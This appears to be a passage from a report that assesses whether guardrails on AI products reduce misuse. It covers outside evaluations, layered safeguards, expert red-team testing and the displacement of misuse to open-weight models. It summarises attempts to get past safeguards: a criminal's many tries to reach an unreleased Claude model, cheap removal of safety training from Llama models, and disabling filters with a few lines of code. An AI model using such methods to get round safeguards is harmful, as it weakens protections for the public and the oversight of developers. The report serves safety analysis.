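Attackers might have avoided Fable because of its safeguards and used an Opus model instead. In that case, the safeguards would have worked as intended but might not have reduced total misuse. It would be fairer to compare detected misuse per unit of usage for each model over the same months, after checking that the company had monitored all the models equally closely.

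### Outside assessments

Independent reviewers have had little data to determine whether guardrails reduce misuse in deployed products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses. It adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about safeguards and monitoring. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a company with fewer published cases of misuse has less of it.

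Another difficulty is that companies use several safeguards at once. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers five practices: filtering a model's training data, training it further to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating it before release. Guardrails are mostly a form of monitoring. If misuse fell after a new model came out, better training or tighter access might be the reason. To isolate the effect of a guardrail, a company would have to change it while keeping the other safeguards the same.

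Government testers, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, can examine safeguards more independently than the companies' own staff. By having experts try to get past a safeguard, testers can measure how much skill and time an attack requires. They can then compare two versions of a product without waiting for a disaster. But using the hours experts spent to estimate how many attacks a safeguard prevents requires assumptions about who the real attackers are and how soon they would give up.

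The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun developing structured ways to turn safeguard test results into estimates of the remaining risk. These estimates would account for how strong each safeguard is, how well the safeguards work together, and how secure the surrounding systems are. They could help a company decide whether to release a model, but would still need to be checked against actual misuse.

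### Displacement to other models

A guardrail on one product may move misuse somewhere else. The clearest example in Anthropic's report is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. A consultant, probably an independent contractor, used Claude to build most of the software, which covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's part in the engineering but had no effect on the finished platform, which runs on the agency's premises with local models.

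Other users already had alternatives. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked offline, and a Chinese military researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while developing electronic warfare software.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that restricting individual products does little to prevent misuse overall once capable models are widely available, mainly because anyone can download and run open-weight models. Developers cannot effectively update the safeguards on copies already downloaded, and users can remove many of those safeguards. According to Clifford, even in GPT-4's time someone could often disable a filter by changing a few lines of code. In one study, researchers reversed the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200.

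This argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models do well. If a harmful project needs a more capable model, losing access to the best ones may slow it or make it fail. Some attackers evidently think that freely downloadable models are not good enough for their purposes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

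The theft of API keys is weaker evidence that attackers need a particular model, because a stolen key also provides free computing power, hides the attacker behind the legitimate owner, and can be resold. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, used one victim's key for about three weeks. They might have wanted the key even if an open-weight model had been equally capable.

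Displacement to other models can reduce a guardrail's overall benefit. Suppose 100 harmful projects would succeed on an unguarded product, and a guardrail stops 90 of them. If the people behind 54 of the blocked projects move to an open-weight model and half of them succeed there, 27 of those projects go ahead anyway. Adding the 10 that the guardrail missed gives 37. The company would record a 90% reduction on its own product, but the overall reduction would be 63%. The difference would be larger if the open-weight model were better or more users were willing to switch.

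Nobody has published measurements of these quantities. A provider can't track a banned user who switches to a model running on their own computer, so measuring them would require help from investigators who trace attacks back from the victims.

When a guardrail drives misuse elsewhere, whether it has succeeded depends on whose losses it was meant to prevent. If a fraudster gives up on one shop and cheats a competitor instead, the guardrail has protected the first shop, but the public is no better off. For a company trying to prevent cyberattacks or weapons development, driving an attacker to another model helps only if it makes the attack less likely or less damaging.
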